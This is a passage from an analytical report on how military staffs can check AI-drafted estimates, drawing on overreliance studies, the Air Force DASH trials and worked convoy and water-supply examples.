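
The detection rate may fall when reviewers hurry. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested this with logic puzzles in which people chose medicines for sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some people saw its advice at once, while others had to give their own answer first.

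In the first experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks, with on-screen timers in every other block. The timers did not significantly increase overreliance. But people kept working faster after the timers disappeared, which made it harder to compare blocks with and without timers. The second experiment therefore put 316 people in separate groups, with or without timers for the whole 20 minutes. In that experiment, choosing an inferior medicine earned half credit for accuracy, and accepting one counted as overreliance.

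| Help from the AI | Timers | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice first | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Advice first | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

When people saw the AI's advice before answering, time pressure raised overreliance by 18 percentage points but lowered accuracy by only three. Without AI, accuracy fell by 15 points. Under pressure, people who saw the advice first also scored about 30% more per minute than those who answered first. Seeing the advice first is a good choice when a mistake means one wrong puzzle, but a staff that could lose 100 hours through one bad estimate might prefer to answer first, which took 14 seconds longer.

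Later work suggests that experts are affected too. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one. Under time pressure they moved further towards the AI's figure, which made these errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

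*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) used a task much closer to staff work. The researchers gave 393 people seven documents of varying reliability about a polluted water supply and asked them to write a reasoned decision on a company's offer to deal with the pollution. Some could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for all or part of the time. The table shows the average essay scores.

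| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people had 10 minutes, they did best with the chatbot from the start, but when they had 30 minutes, they seemed to do better by working alone first. The reversal was statistically significant, but many of the separate comparisons were not. The nonsignificant comparisons included the advantage of early access over no access at 10 minutes and all the differences between essay scores at 30 minutes.

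Extra time did little for people who had the chatbot early. Those who had it throughout gained 1.2 points from the additional 20 minutes, compared with three points for those without it. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout correctly judged the trustworthiness of only 34% of the documents, compared with 44% for people without it. If staff officers behave similarly, giving them more time with a draft won't necessarily lead to more checking. An officer who has time might do better to read the reports before opening the draft.

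A staff can't assume that its reviewers will catch more errors in an enemy estimate just because those errors matter more. The evidence on higher stakes is mixed. Participants in *Raising the Stakes* (2025) took longer to decide when the stakes were higher, but they tended to defer more often to wrong AI advice. The increase in deference was not statistically significant. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, larger bonuses reduced overreliance.

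### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has tested what happens when software produces plans much faster than people can. Its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) bring military operators and software developers together in Las Vegas for about two weeks at a time.

In the summer of 2025, DASH-2 tested tools that match weapons to targets. The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy "on par" with people's. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the project, was more cautious. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports him saying that the tools generated 10 courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took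 16 minutes to generate three, but that some of the AI's plans were not viable.

The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude describes a weapon with an infrared sensor being assigned to a target under cloud. Someone who reads only the pairing of weapon and target would see nothing wrong. Henley also says that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

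Each option on its own is a good candidate for checking, because checking takes one minute and people needed more than five to produce one, a ratio of about 0.2. The difficulty is that checking all 6,000 options would take 100 hours. If only 70% were valid, 1,800 would be bad.

A staff wouldn't need to check every recommendation. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, notes that the tools ranked their recommendations, and checking the top three for each of 20 problems would take only an hour. But a tool that doesn't account for cloud when it generates options may not account for it when it ranks them either, and all three could then fail for the same reason. In that case, checking which factors the tool uses would be quicker. An officer who discovered that it had no weather data could rule out every infrared weapon for the cloudy targets at once.

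DASH-3 moved on to whole courses of action that September. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that the AI systems produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were valid.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, qualified the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The 97% figure is for one tool, whose developers had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for it. The people had about 20 pages to read and remember. They worked under deliberately imposed stress, with unfamiliar data, on problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. The organisers also introduced weather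 effects by hand because the simulation couldn't fully include them, so the 97% is weak evidence that the tools had overcome the kind of error Claude described. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The public accounts don't establish whether the tools were language models. They describe algorithms and "microservices", which are small programs that each do one job. Ohlund warned about language models that haven't been trained on military jargon, which suggests that some teams used them or might do so, but he did not say which. Software that searches combinations of aircraft and weapons could produce the same results without a language model. The 97% therefore can't be used to judge the reliability of a fuel or terrain estimate from ChatGPT Mil.

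In May 2026 the Air Force connected tools for three successive jobs: deciding what could be done about a target, choosing the means and generating courses of action. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now finish five or six. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported in July that the data were still being analyzed. Linking tools can compound errors. If each of three steps were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, the whole chain would be right 91% of the time. At 90% per step, that would fall to 73%.

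The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) describes another two-week trial that July, which also used tools that recommend actions and generate courses of action. None of the results found so far from these trials includes the operators' detection rate.

### When less checking is reasonable

If models become accurate enough, skipping checks will be the right choice. At an error rate of 3%, the terrain check in the example would take 3 hours and avoid an expected loss of only 2.1 hours. The staff could spend that time on the enemy estimate instead.

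The terrain check is worth the time only if the error rate is above about 4.3%, so a staff needs evidence that the rate is lower before skipping it. Because the check misses three errors in ten, the staff would have to check 99 estimates in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 4.3%. This would take more than three months at one estimate a day, and a new model or an unfamiliar type of terrain could make the record out of date. Headquarters could reach 99 sooner by pooling their results.

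A better model can also lead to more wrong estimates reaching the commander. Suppose the error rate for terrain estimates falls from 10% to 4%, and the staff stops checking them because a check now takes more time than it is expected to save. The check used to catch seven errors in ten, so the share of wrong estimates reaching the commander rises from 3% to 4%. The change is still reasonable by the rule, since the total of checking time and expected loss falls from 6 hours to 4, but a commander who hears only that the model has improved might expect fewer errors.

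Huang and colleagues show that a reviewer may skip a check worth doing, because the person who decides whether to check often bears less of the loss than the institution does. If the model is wrong 8% of the time, the terrain check avoids 5.6 hours of expected loss and is well worth the 3 hours it takes. A reviewer who gives the loss only half its true weight would value the check at 2.8 hours and skip it. In Huang and colleagues' model, this can leave an institution worse off after it adopts a more capable AI, even though everyone in it acts rationally. The institution can reduce the problem by rewarding checking that it can observe.

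Reviewers also need practice. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a "reliability paradox", in which a more accurate AI gives people fewer failures to learn from. The smallest share of cases that people must handle without relying on the AI to keep their skill is

γ / (φπ + γ),

where γ is the rate at which skill fades, φ is the rate at which people learn from the AI's failures and π is how often it fails. As π falls, the share rises. For radiologists the model puts it at 92%, or 67% if checking a correct answer teaches half as much as dealing with a failure. These figures depend heavily on the assumed learning rates and do not apply directly to terrain analysts. But a staff that stopped checking terrain estimates altogether might find that nobody could do the check properly when a new model made it necessary again. Checking one estimate in five at random would take an average of 36 minutes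 per estimate, and would keep both the error record and the reviewers' skills more current.

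## Choosing which claims to check within one estimate

Confirming the names, dates and distances in an estimate does not test the inference behind its recommendation. These claims are tempting to check because each takes a minute or two and gives a clear answer. After confirming them, the reviewer may trust the inference without having tested it.

### Twenty claims on one page

Suppose a brigade must move a supply convoy tonight by either an eastern or a western road. It has used the western road safely all week. A model's draft recommends the eastern road, calling it shorter and low-risk, and supports this with 20 claims.

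| No. | Claim | Checking cost | Would a likely error change the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The convoy has 40 trucks | 2 minutes | No |
| 2 | It starts from Arden | 2 minutes | No |
| 3 | It leaves at 2100 | 2 minutes | No |
| 4 | It must reach Brill by 0500 | 2 minutes | No |
| 5 | The eastern road is 60 km long | 2 minutes | No |
| 6 | The western road is 90 km long | 2 minutes | No |
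| 7 | The trucks will average 20 km an hour | 2 minutes | No |
| 8 | The eastern road takes 3 hours | 2 minutes | No |
| 9 | The western road takes 4.5 hours | 2 minutes | No |
| 10 | Sunset is at 1940 | 2 minutes | No |
| 11 | The bridge on the eastern road is at Corley | 2 minutes | No |
| 12 | Engineers surveyed it on Monday | 2 minutes | No |
| 13 | The bridge is rated class 50 | 2 minutes | Yes |
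| 14 | The heaviest truck is class 47 | 2 minutes | Yes |
| 15 | Yesterday's report put enemy guns 27 km from the road | 2 minutes | Yes |
| 16 | Those guns have a range of 25 km | 2 minutes | Yes |
| 17 | The guns have not moved since | 15 minutes, by a cleared analyst | Yes |
| 18 | The bridge is still undamaged | 1 hour, by drone | Yes |
| 19 | No other enemy guns can reach the road | 6 hours, by several analysts | Yes |
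| 20 | The enemy does not plan to attack the road tonight | No check available | Yes |

Suppose each of the first 16 claims has a 2% chance of being wrong and each of the last four a 20% chance. A reviewer spends 32 minutes confirming the first 16. That is 80% of the page, but if errors are independent, the chance that at least one hard claim is wrong is still

1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59, or 59%.

The half-hour review lowered the chance of an error anywhere on the page from 70% to 59%. The recommendation depends on only eight of the claims, and the chance of an error among those eight fell less, from 62% to 59%.

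The result depends on the claims being independent of one another. If all four hard claims came from the same report and were right or wrong together, the chance of an error among them would be 20%.

Claims 13 to 16 are both easy to check and important. For example, the reviewer could check the bridge's rating in two minutes, and if it were class 40, the heaviest trucks could not normally use it. Checking the other 12 easy claims before any that could change the plan is a mistake.

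### What the easy checks say about the hard claims

If the same fault can cause errors in both the easy-to-check and hard-to-check claims, finding that the easy ones are correct makes the hard ones more likely to be correct too. Suppose one draft in ten uses last week's files by mistake, and in those drafts 20% of the easy claims and 65% of the hard ones are wrong. In the other nine, every easy claim is right and 15% of the hard ones are wrong. Across all ten drafts, the average error rates are 2% for easy claims and 20% for hard ones.

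In this case, the chance of at least one hard error is 53% before any checks. If all 16 easy claims pass, the model almost certainly used the right files, but the chance falls only to 48% because hard claims can be wrong for other reasons. If even one easy claim fails, the model must have used the wrong files, and the chance rises to 98%.

In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) gave 16 small language models requests that each combined five factual questions on one topic. They found that a model's accuracy on a question was linked to whether it had answered the preceding ones correctly. After four correct answers in a row, accuracy on the next was 57%, compared with a baseline of 30%. After three errors in a row, it dropped from 45% to 24%. Half of the topics were popular Wikipedia pages and half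 were obscure ones, so a run of correct answers may be partly due to the model knowing the topic.

That would still help a reviewer, but only with similar claims. A model that copies the convoy's start time correctly may still misjudge what the enemy will do. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that longer answers were less accurate mainly because models ran out of reliable knowledge, not because one error led to another. If so, correct facts early in a draft are weak evidence for later claims that go beyond what the model knows.

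An easy check can also pass a wrong claim. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined 256 numerical claims in research papers that AI agents had written. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only looked for the number in the files would have accepted 87–95% of these. A reviewer of claim 15 should therefore confirm that 27 km is the distance from the guns to the road, not to Brill.

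A reviewer cannot safely use the model's confidence to choose which claims to check. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models on tasks with exact answers, such as multiplying matrices. The models' confidence scores often failed to distinguish correct individual items from incorrect ones, although they worked better for whole lines.

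### What people check in AI answers

No study found so far records which claims reviewers check in a staff estimate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to AI advisers that organisations provide to their customers, patients or employees. It lists 18 studies, six of which examined whether people verified the AI's output. None varied the type of content to see whether people check some kinds of claim more than others. It is plausible that reviewers confirm dates and trust inferences, but this is untested.

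The review also warns that promoting a tool as reliable or already vetted encourages people to treat its output as checked. Officers could assume the same about a Pentagon-supplied chatbot, though the review did not cover military users.

An experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), *To Believe or Not To Believe*, comes closest to testing the idea. They asked 162 members of the public to judge AI answers about three science articles, with 30% of the answers deliberately wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw three relevant passages, and a third saw only a language model's explanation. For simple answers, such as where a study took place, the type of support made no clear difference to how accurately people judged them. For answers that drew on more of the text, such as the main finding or the recommended actions, people who saw the explanation judged less accurately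 and accepted more answers than people who had the full article.

Across simple and complex answers, the published averages imply that people accepted about 60% of the wrong answers when they had an explanation, 26% with the article and 19% with the passages. The comparison between the two kinds of answer was exploratory. People with explanations couldn't open the article, so officers who can open the source reports may do better.

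Surveys suggest people check AI output more selectively than systematically. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues asked Americans in May 2025 whether they check AI output. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they did so at least sometimes, and 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious. Kelley and colleagues point out that checking on suspicion misses errors that don't look suspicious. Participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they decided whether to check based on relevance, risk and intuition. Another survey, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), found that people did not verify answers consistently.

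Researchers who watched people's behaviour saw less checking than the surveys suggest. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked a very small sample of 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Their rates of hovering over or clicking on the references stayed below 25% for every chatbot, but most of their satisfaction scores were high.

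Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tracked the web pages that 199 people opened while answering questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some people always checked and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on personal traits, such as how much they already trusted chatbots, and not on the answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), people who kept more of the planted errors tended to paste in whole paragraphs and skim the prominent parts of a text, while those who kept fewer read the task carefully first and edited specific passages. If officers differ as much, a staff that lets each reviewer choose what to check will get very uneven checks.

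### Targeted and random checks in auditing

Financial auditors face a similar problem because they can't inspect every transaction in a large company. They usually check some items because of their size or risk, such as a very large payment or an estimate that depends on the managers' judgement, and may then check a random sample of the rest. The targeted checks cover the items where an error would matter most, but they provide little evidence about the other items because the auditor chose unusual ones. Every remaining item has a chance of being in the random sample, so the sample's error rate is evidence about the items left unchecked.

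Small random samples are much better at finding widespread errors than isolated ones. Suppose a reviewer draws three of the 12 minor claims in the convoy draft. If only one of the 12 is wrong, the sample has a 25% chance of including it. If six are wrong, perhaps because the model used an old movement order, the chance of drawing at least one is

1 − (6/12 × 5/11 × 4/10) = 0.91, or 91%.

Checking the sample can therefore turn up signs of a bad source in six minutes, but it can't show that all 12 claims are right. The reviewer has to choose the claims randomly, for example by drawing numbered slips, because a reviewer who picks by eye may keep choosing the same convenient claims. A staff that records the results over many drafts can also find out whether its 2% figure is realistic.

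### A procedure for one page

1. Start with the recommendation and list what must be true for it to hold. Then suppose each claim false in turn, and mark the ones that would change the recommendation.
2. Check the marked claims first, in order of gain per hour.
3. Draw a few of the remaining claims at random and check those.
4. List what nobody checked, with the reason and what would change if the claim were false.

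Working backward from the recommendation also reveals claims that the draft never states, such as the assumption that the trucks have enough fuel for the eastern road. Software that checks citations would not find these. *DEER* (2025), a test of AI-written expert reports, notes that existing citation checkers typically look only at sentences that carry a citation. A claim about the enemy's plans may well not have a citation.

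On the convoy page, a reviewer could check claims 13 to 16 in 8 minutes, get an answer about the guns' position in 15 minutes, and check three random claims in 6 minutes. The total is 29 minutes, slightly less than it takes to confirm all 16 easy claims. If the checks are perfect and find no errors, the chance of an error among the eight important claims falls from 62% to 49%, compared with 59% after confirming the easy claims. Having a drone inspect the bridge as well would take another hour and lower the chance to 36%.

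If no drone was free, the list of unchecked claims might read:

> We can't check claim 18, that the bridge is undamaged, because no drone is available before departure. Analysts would need six hours to check claim 19, that no other guns can reach the road. No check is available for claim 20, that the enemy does not plan to attack the road tonight. If any of these three claims is false, we recommend the western road instead. We had no time to check nine minor claims. Three others, drawn at random, were correct, and an error in the nine is unlikely to change the recommendation.

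A commander who discarded every unchecked claim as false would lose many sound ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that traced numbers to their sources, and human reviewers agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all the claims. People could trace 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in another.

### When no check exists

The hard claims may go unchecked because there is no way to check them, not because anyone is careless. This is largely true of claim 20, since telling the reviewer to start with the most important claim does not give them a way to check it.

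A reviewer may still be able to check part of such a claim, as with the drone search for the bridging trucks. An attack on the road would need troops within reach of it, so the reviewer can ask whether anyone has searched the nearby woods today.

The reviewer should present the rest as an assumption, which is also what ODNI's analytic standards require of intelligence analysts, and say what the commander can do about it:

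> We assume the enemy does not plan to attack the eastern road tonight. We cannot check this. If we are wrong, the convoy could lose trucks and the brigade could run short of supplies. The western road adds 90 minutes and still meets the deadline. If anyone reports enemy troops moving towards Corley before 2100, send the convoy west.

This wording may change the recommendation. The eastern road depends on three unchecked claims and saves 90 minutes that the convoy doesn't need, so the commander may prefer the western road even without new information. If the deadline were half past midnight, only the eastern road would get the trucks there in time, and the commander would have to accept the risk or ask for a later deadline.

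## Writing the estimate so that errors are cheap to find

Before checking any of the 20 claims on the convoy page, the reviewer had to work out which ones could change the recommendation. The drafter can do much of that work in advance, and when the drafter is a language model, an officer can give it a template to fill in. A good template makes errors quicker to find or harder to miss, but a template can also make a page look more orderly without doing either.

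### Whether a justification exposes the error

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term error verifiability for how well a model's justification lets a reader tell whether its answer is right. Counting readers' correct verdicts measures this poorly, because a reader who accepts every answer still scores well if the model is usually right.

Their balanced score therefore sorts answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether a reader who sees only the answer judges it correctly.

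| | Reader misjudges the answer alone | Reader judges the answer alone correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | *a*: the justification should expose the error | *b*: it should not hide the error |
| Right answer | *c*: it should show that the answer is right | *d*: it should not raise false doubts |

Each letter is the share of answers in that group that readers judge correctly once they also see the justification. The score is the average:

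balanced score = (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) / 4.

A reader who accepts everything gets 0, 0, 1 and 1, for a score of 0.5, the same as guessing. A perfect score is 1.

Zhu and colleagues tested 19 university students on answers to competition mathematics problems, half of them wrong. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. The difference is about four judgements in roughly 145, so it doesn't show that justifications do harm, but there is no sign that they helped. The students could not use calculators or scratch paper, which ruled out some of the quick checks that a written calculation makes possible, so an officer with a spreadsheet might get more out of the justifications.

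The paper's other ratings come from three small language models used in place of people. Zhu and colleagues describe the models' agreement with the students as high, but it was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which statisticians usually call moderate.

These raters found it harder to judge the work of more accurate models. The table gives results for five of the seven models compared.

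| Model | School problems solved | Balanced score | Competition problems solved | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 32.9% | 0.765 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 46.5% | 0.764 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 90.3% | 0.833 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 98.5% | 0.567 |
| Qwen3 | 97.8% | 0.653 | 98.0% | 0.516 |

Llama4-Maverick is an exception on the competition problems, where it was accurate and also had the highest score. DeepSeek-V3 shows the usual pattern. When it got a school problem wrong, the raters caught only 7% of the errors they had missed from the answer alone, and 26% of the errors they had spotted from the answer alone.

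Zhu and colleagues suspect that training makes wrong answers read as smoothly as right ones. After developers trained one model, Tulu 3.1, on preferences between answers, the raters' detection of its hard-to-spot errors on the school problems fell from 72% to 60%. But a strong model's remaining errors may simply be on harder problems, which small raters can't solve either, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a staff that gets a better model should not assume that the remaining errors will be as easy to find as the old ones.

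### Better wording and better information

Zhu and colleagues then had a model rewrite justifications as numbered steps, in formal prose or in fewer words. On the school problems, all three styles lowered the score for all three models tested, by 0.015 to 0.080. On the competition problems, the effects were small and mixed. The models' confidence was often a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Rewording the least confident answers to sound uncertain usually gained less than 0.02, and hedging every answer generally worked just as well.

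Adding information did help. In mathematics, the score rose by 0.024 to 0.083 when a model compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. This didn't work consistently on factual questions, but the score on those rose by 0.026 to 0.086 when a stronger model checked each claim and its objections appeared in the text. Such a note points the reader to a specific claim, unlike a general argument against the answer.

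A staff could copy the mathematics method by having a model draft an estimate several times and listing the figures that differ. But the drafts may agree on a wrong figure if they all use the same outdated stock report.

Layout may affect people more than it affected the models that rated these rewrites. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked the same kind of mathematics solutions in one of four forms. They judged 73.5% correctly in plain text, 80.6% when they could step through coloured text, 82.5% in program-like lines and 85.6% in a graph of the steps. They also identified the faulty step more often with the graph, 85% of the time compared with 66%.

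Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, and the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. But greater suspicion alone would not have made students so much better at locating the faulty step. The new forms also put a summary of the problem's numbers beside the solution, so students could compare the two without scrolling. Zhu and colleagues' numbered steps had no such summary, and their raters could not benefit from colour or position.

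### A test for any format

Under the rule used earlier for choosing checks, a format helps if it makes checking take less effort or raises the detection rate. Being easier to read is not enough by itself. A staff has to measure both effort and detection, because a format can improve one and worsen the other.

*HoT* (2025) describes Highlighted Chain of Thought, a method that colours the facts in a question and marks where the model's answer uses them. When 63 students judged answers with and without the colours, the colours cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds, but they also cut the share of wrong answers that students caught from 72% to 55%.

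With the colours, a reviewer with the same results would check 100 short drafts, ten of them wrong, in 79 minutes instead of 104, but would miss about 1.7 more errors. Counting only these two effects, the colours would be worth using only if a missed error delayed the unit by less than 15 minutes. They would also prevent about five false alarms, which is a benefit if each one leads somebody to redo a sound estimate.

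Two other experiments measured how long people took to check an answer against its source. Irons and colleagues timed people in their comparison of full articles, relevant passages and AI explanations. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested SymGen, a method that links the figures in a text to the table they came from.

| Format | Compared with | Checking time | Wrong answers caught |
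|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured facts (*HoT*) | The same text without colours | 47 seconds, down from 62 | 55%, down from 72% |
| Linked figures (Torroba Hennigen and colleagues) | The same text without links | 119 seconds, down from 150 | No difference found |
| Three passages (Irons and colleagues) | The full article | 33 seconds, down from 46 | About 81%, against 74% |
| AI explanation (Irons and colleagues) | The full article | 25 seconds, down from 46 | About 40%, down from 74% |

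The links pass the test because they saved time with no apparent loss of error detection. The passages seem to pass too, although the published averages imply that people who saw them rejected about 16% of correct answers, compared with 9% for people with the full article. The AI explanation cut checking time the most, by about 45%, but people who saw it also missed the most errors. A headquarters that measured only checking time could therefore have chosen the worst format in the table.

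### Five things to build into the page

No experiment found so far has tested numbered assumptions, expiry times or sensitivity lines, so the case for them is an inference from the test above. Some direct evidence supports computed and linked figures.

Numbering the assumptions lets the staff refer to them quickly. Each assumption also needs an owner and an expiry. The owner is the person most likely to notice if the assumption stops being true, so a reviewer who doubts it knows whom to ask. The expiry is a time or event after which nobody should rely on the assumption without asking again.

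Separating inputs from results lets a reviewer look at the evidence before seeing the model's conclusions. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows food scientists what the software retrieved before it shows them the answer. Six researchers tried it, and some inspected the evidence before revealing the answer and traced discrepancies back to that evidence. With so few people and no comparison group, the study can't show that this order helps reviewers find more errors. Commanders usually want the conclusion first, so a staff may need one order for the briefing and another for the review.

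A spreadsheet or program should calculate the figures. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues compared how accurately models solved problems in prose and by writing a program. On 200 school problems containing a very large number, writing a program raised GPT-4's accuracy from 64.0% to 79.5% and GPT-3.5's from 53.5% to 73.0%. It made almost no difference on the original problems, which had ordinary numbers. Both models are old, and current ones may need less help with arithmetic. But a reviewer can still change one input and rerun a program, instead of recalculating every later number in a paragraph by hand.

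Each number in the estimate should link to its source cell. In SymGen, the model writes a reference such as "points scored by the home team" where the number should go, and software fills in the value from the table. Readers can point at the number to see which cell it came from. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested this on 60 people who checked summaries of basketball games, some containing a number from the wrong cell. With links, people finished in about 20% less time but caught no more errors, even though the links exposed them, for example by showing the label "rebounds" where the text discussed points.

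Finally, a sensitivity line shows how far each input can move before the recommendation changes. The reviewer can then see which inputs to check and how precisely. If the recommendation is the same for anything between 400 and 680 soldiers, the reviewer doesn't need to settle whether the right number is 600 or 610.

### One paragraph written twice

Suppose a model drafts this for a battalion that must defend a position for three days. The figures are fictitious.

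> The battalion is well placed for water. Each soldier will use about 8 litres a day in the expected heat, in line with planning guidance, so the battalion will need roughly 14,400 litres for three days. It has 6,400 litres on hand and gets regular deliveries from brigade, so supply comfortably exceeds demand and no extra water needs to be moved forward.

The same estimate in the new form starts with its inputs (I) and assumptions (A):

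| No. | Input or assumption | Value | Source or owner | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | Soldiers drawing water | 600 | Strength report, 0600 today, cell D14 | Next report |
| I2 | Water on hand | 6,400 litres | Stock report, 0500 today, cell F8 | Next report |
| I3 | Length of the defence | 3 days | Brigade order, paragraph 3 | Next order |
| A1 | Daily use per soldier | 8 litres | Medical officer | 1800 today, when the new forecast arrives |
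| A2 | Brigade deliveries at 0600 on days 2 and 3 | 5,000 litres each | Brigade supply officer | 2000 today |

The results follow, calculated by a spreadsheet:

> Need: I1 × A1 × I3 = 14,400 litres.
>
> Supply: I2 + 2 × A2 = 16,400 litres.
>
> Margin: 2,000 litres. The lowest stock before the end of the defence is 1,600 litres, just before the delivery on day 2.
>
> Recommendation: do not move extra water forward.
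>
> Sensitivity: the recommendation changes if more than 683 soldiers draw water, if each uses more than 9.1 litres a day, or if either delivery fails.

Both versions wrongly leave out an attached company of 100 soldiers, who will also draw water. The battalion therefore needs 16,800 litres and will be 400 litres short. The number 600 doesn't appear in the paragraph version. In the structured version, a reviewer who opens cell D14 finds the label "battalion strength" and, in the row below, "attached: 100". Changing I1 to 700 shows the shortage.

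The next table compares the work of checking each version. The times are invented too.

| What the reviewer needs to find out | From the paragraph | From the structured version |
|---|---|---|
| How many soldiers the draft counts, and whether that is everyone | Divide 14,400 by 24, then find the strength report: 6 minutes | Open the linked cell: 1 minute |
| Whether 8 litres is right | Find out which guidance the model used, then look it up: 10 minutes | Ask the medical officer: 3 minutes |
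| How much water is on hand | Find the latest stock report: 4 minutes | Open the linked cell: 1 minute |
| What brigade will deliver, and when | Find the right person and ask: 5 minutes | Ask the named officer to confirm A2: 3 minutes |
| Whether the calculation is right | Rebuild it: 5 minutes | Read the formulas and rerun them: 1 minute |
| Which errors would matter | Try several values by hand: 5 minutes | Test one limit from the sensitivity line: 1 minute |
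| Total | 35 minutes | 10 minutes |

The structured version also makes the battalion's dependence on deliveries harder to overlook than the reassuring phrase "regular deliveries" does. The battalion will run short if brigade misses even one. If the truck is only late on day 2, the 1,600 litres will last eight hours.

### Where the structure fails

If the number of soldiers is wrong, a spreadsheet's result will be wrong even when its arithmetic is correct. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues judged more than 99% of SymGen's links to be correct, but warn that the text around a correct link can still be wrong. In I1, for example, cell D14 does contain 600, but that isn't the number of soldiers drawing water, so a reviewer who only checks that the number in the text matches the cell will approve it.

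The reviewer found the attached company only because somebody had entered it in the next row. Lee and colleagues note that people can't check for information missing from both the retrieved data and their own knowledge. If the company had arrived after the strength report and nobody had told the reviewer, every link would have worked, but the estimate would still have included too little water.

The sensitivity line changes one input at a time, so it can miss small errors that add up. If 650 soldiers each use 8.5 litres a day, both inputs are within their limits, but the battalion needs 16,575 litres and has only 16,400. The spreadsheet would show the shortfall if someone entered both values. For inputs that tend to rise together, the drafter should test a combination and include the result.

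Readers may also skip the assumptions. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites a worldwide survey in which 66% of employees trusted a language model's output without checking it. A long list of assumptions may reassure readers that nothing was missed. The drafter can keep the list short by including only assumptions that could change the recommendation. The spreadsheet can also replace the recommendation with "A2 has expired" at 2000, so that nobody can use the old result without noticing.

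Structuring the estimate also takes time. If it adds 20 minutes to drafting and saves 25 minutes on each check, the staff lose 20 minutes if they never check the estimate and save five if they check it once. If they check it twice a day for three days, they save 130 minutes, less the time spent keeping the links and owners up to date.

A model can fill in the template faster than an officer can, but its entries also need checking. For example, it might name the medical officer as the owner of an assumption that the medical officer has never seen. Weaker models may also do worse work in a strict format. In a test on 32 finance questions, with no worked examples provided, requiring linked references reduced the share of acceptable answers from 94% to 66% for GPT-3.5, but only from 94% to 88% for GPT-4. Some questions don't need a template. If an officer has just phoned to ask whether the water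 trailer is full, one sentence with the answer, the name of the person who gave it and the time of the call is enough.

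## Dividing the checking among staff sections and an independent cell

Once an estimate takes only ten minutes to check, a staff has time for two people to check it. But the second check adds little if both people miss the same errors. That is more likely when they use the same data, know each other's verdicts or rely on the same language model.

### Three ways to assign the check

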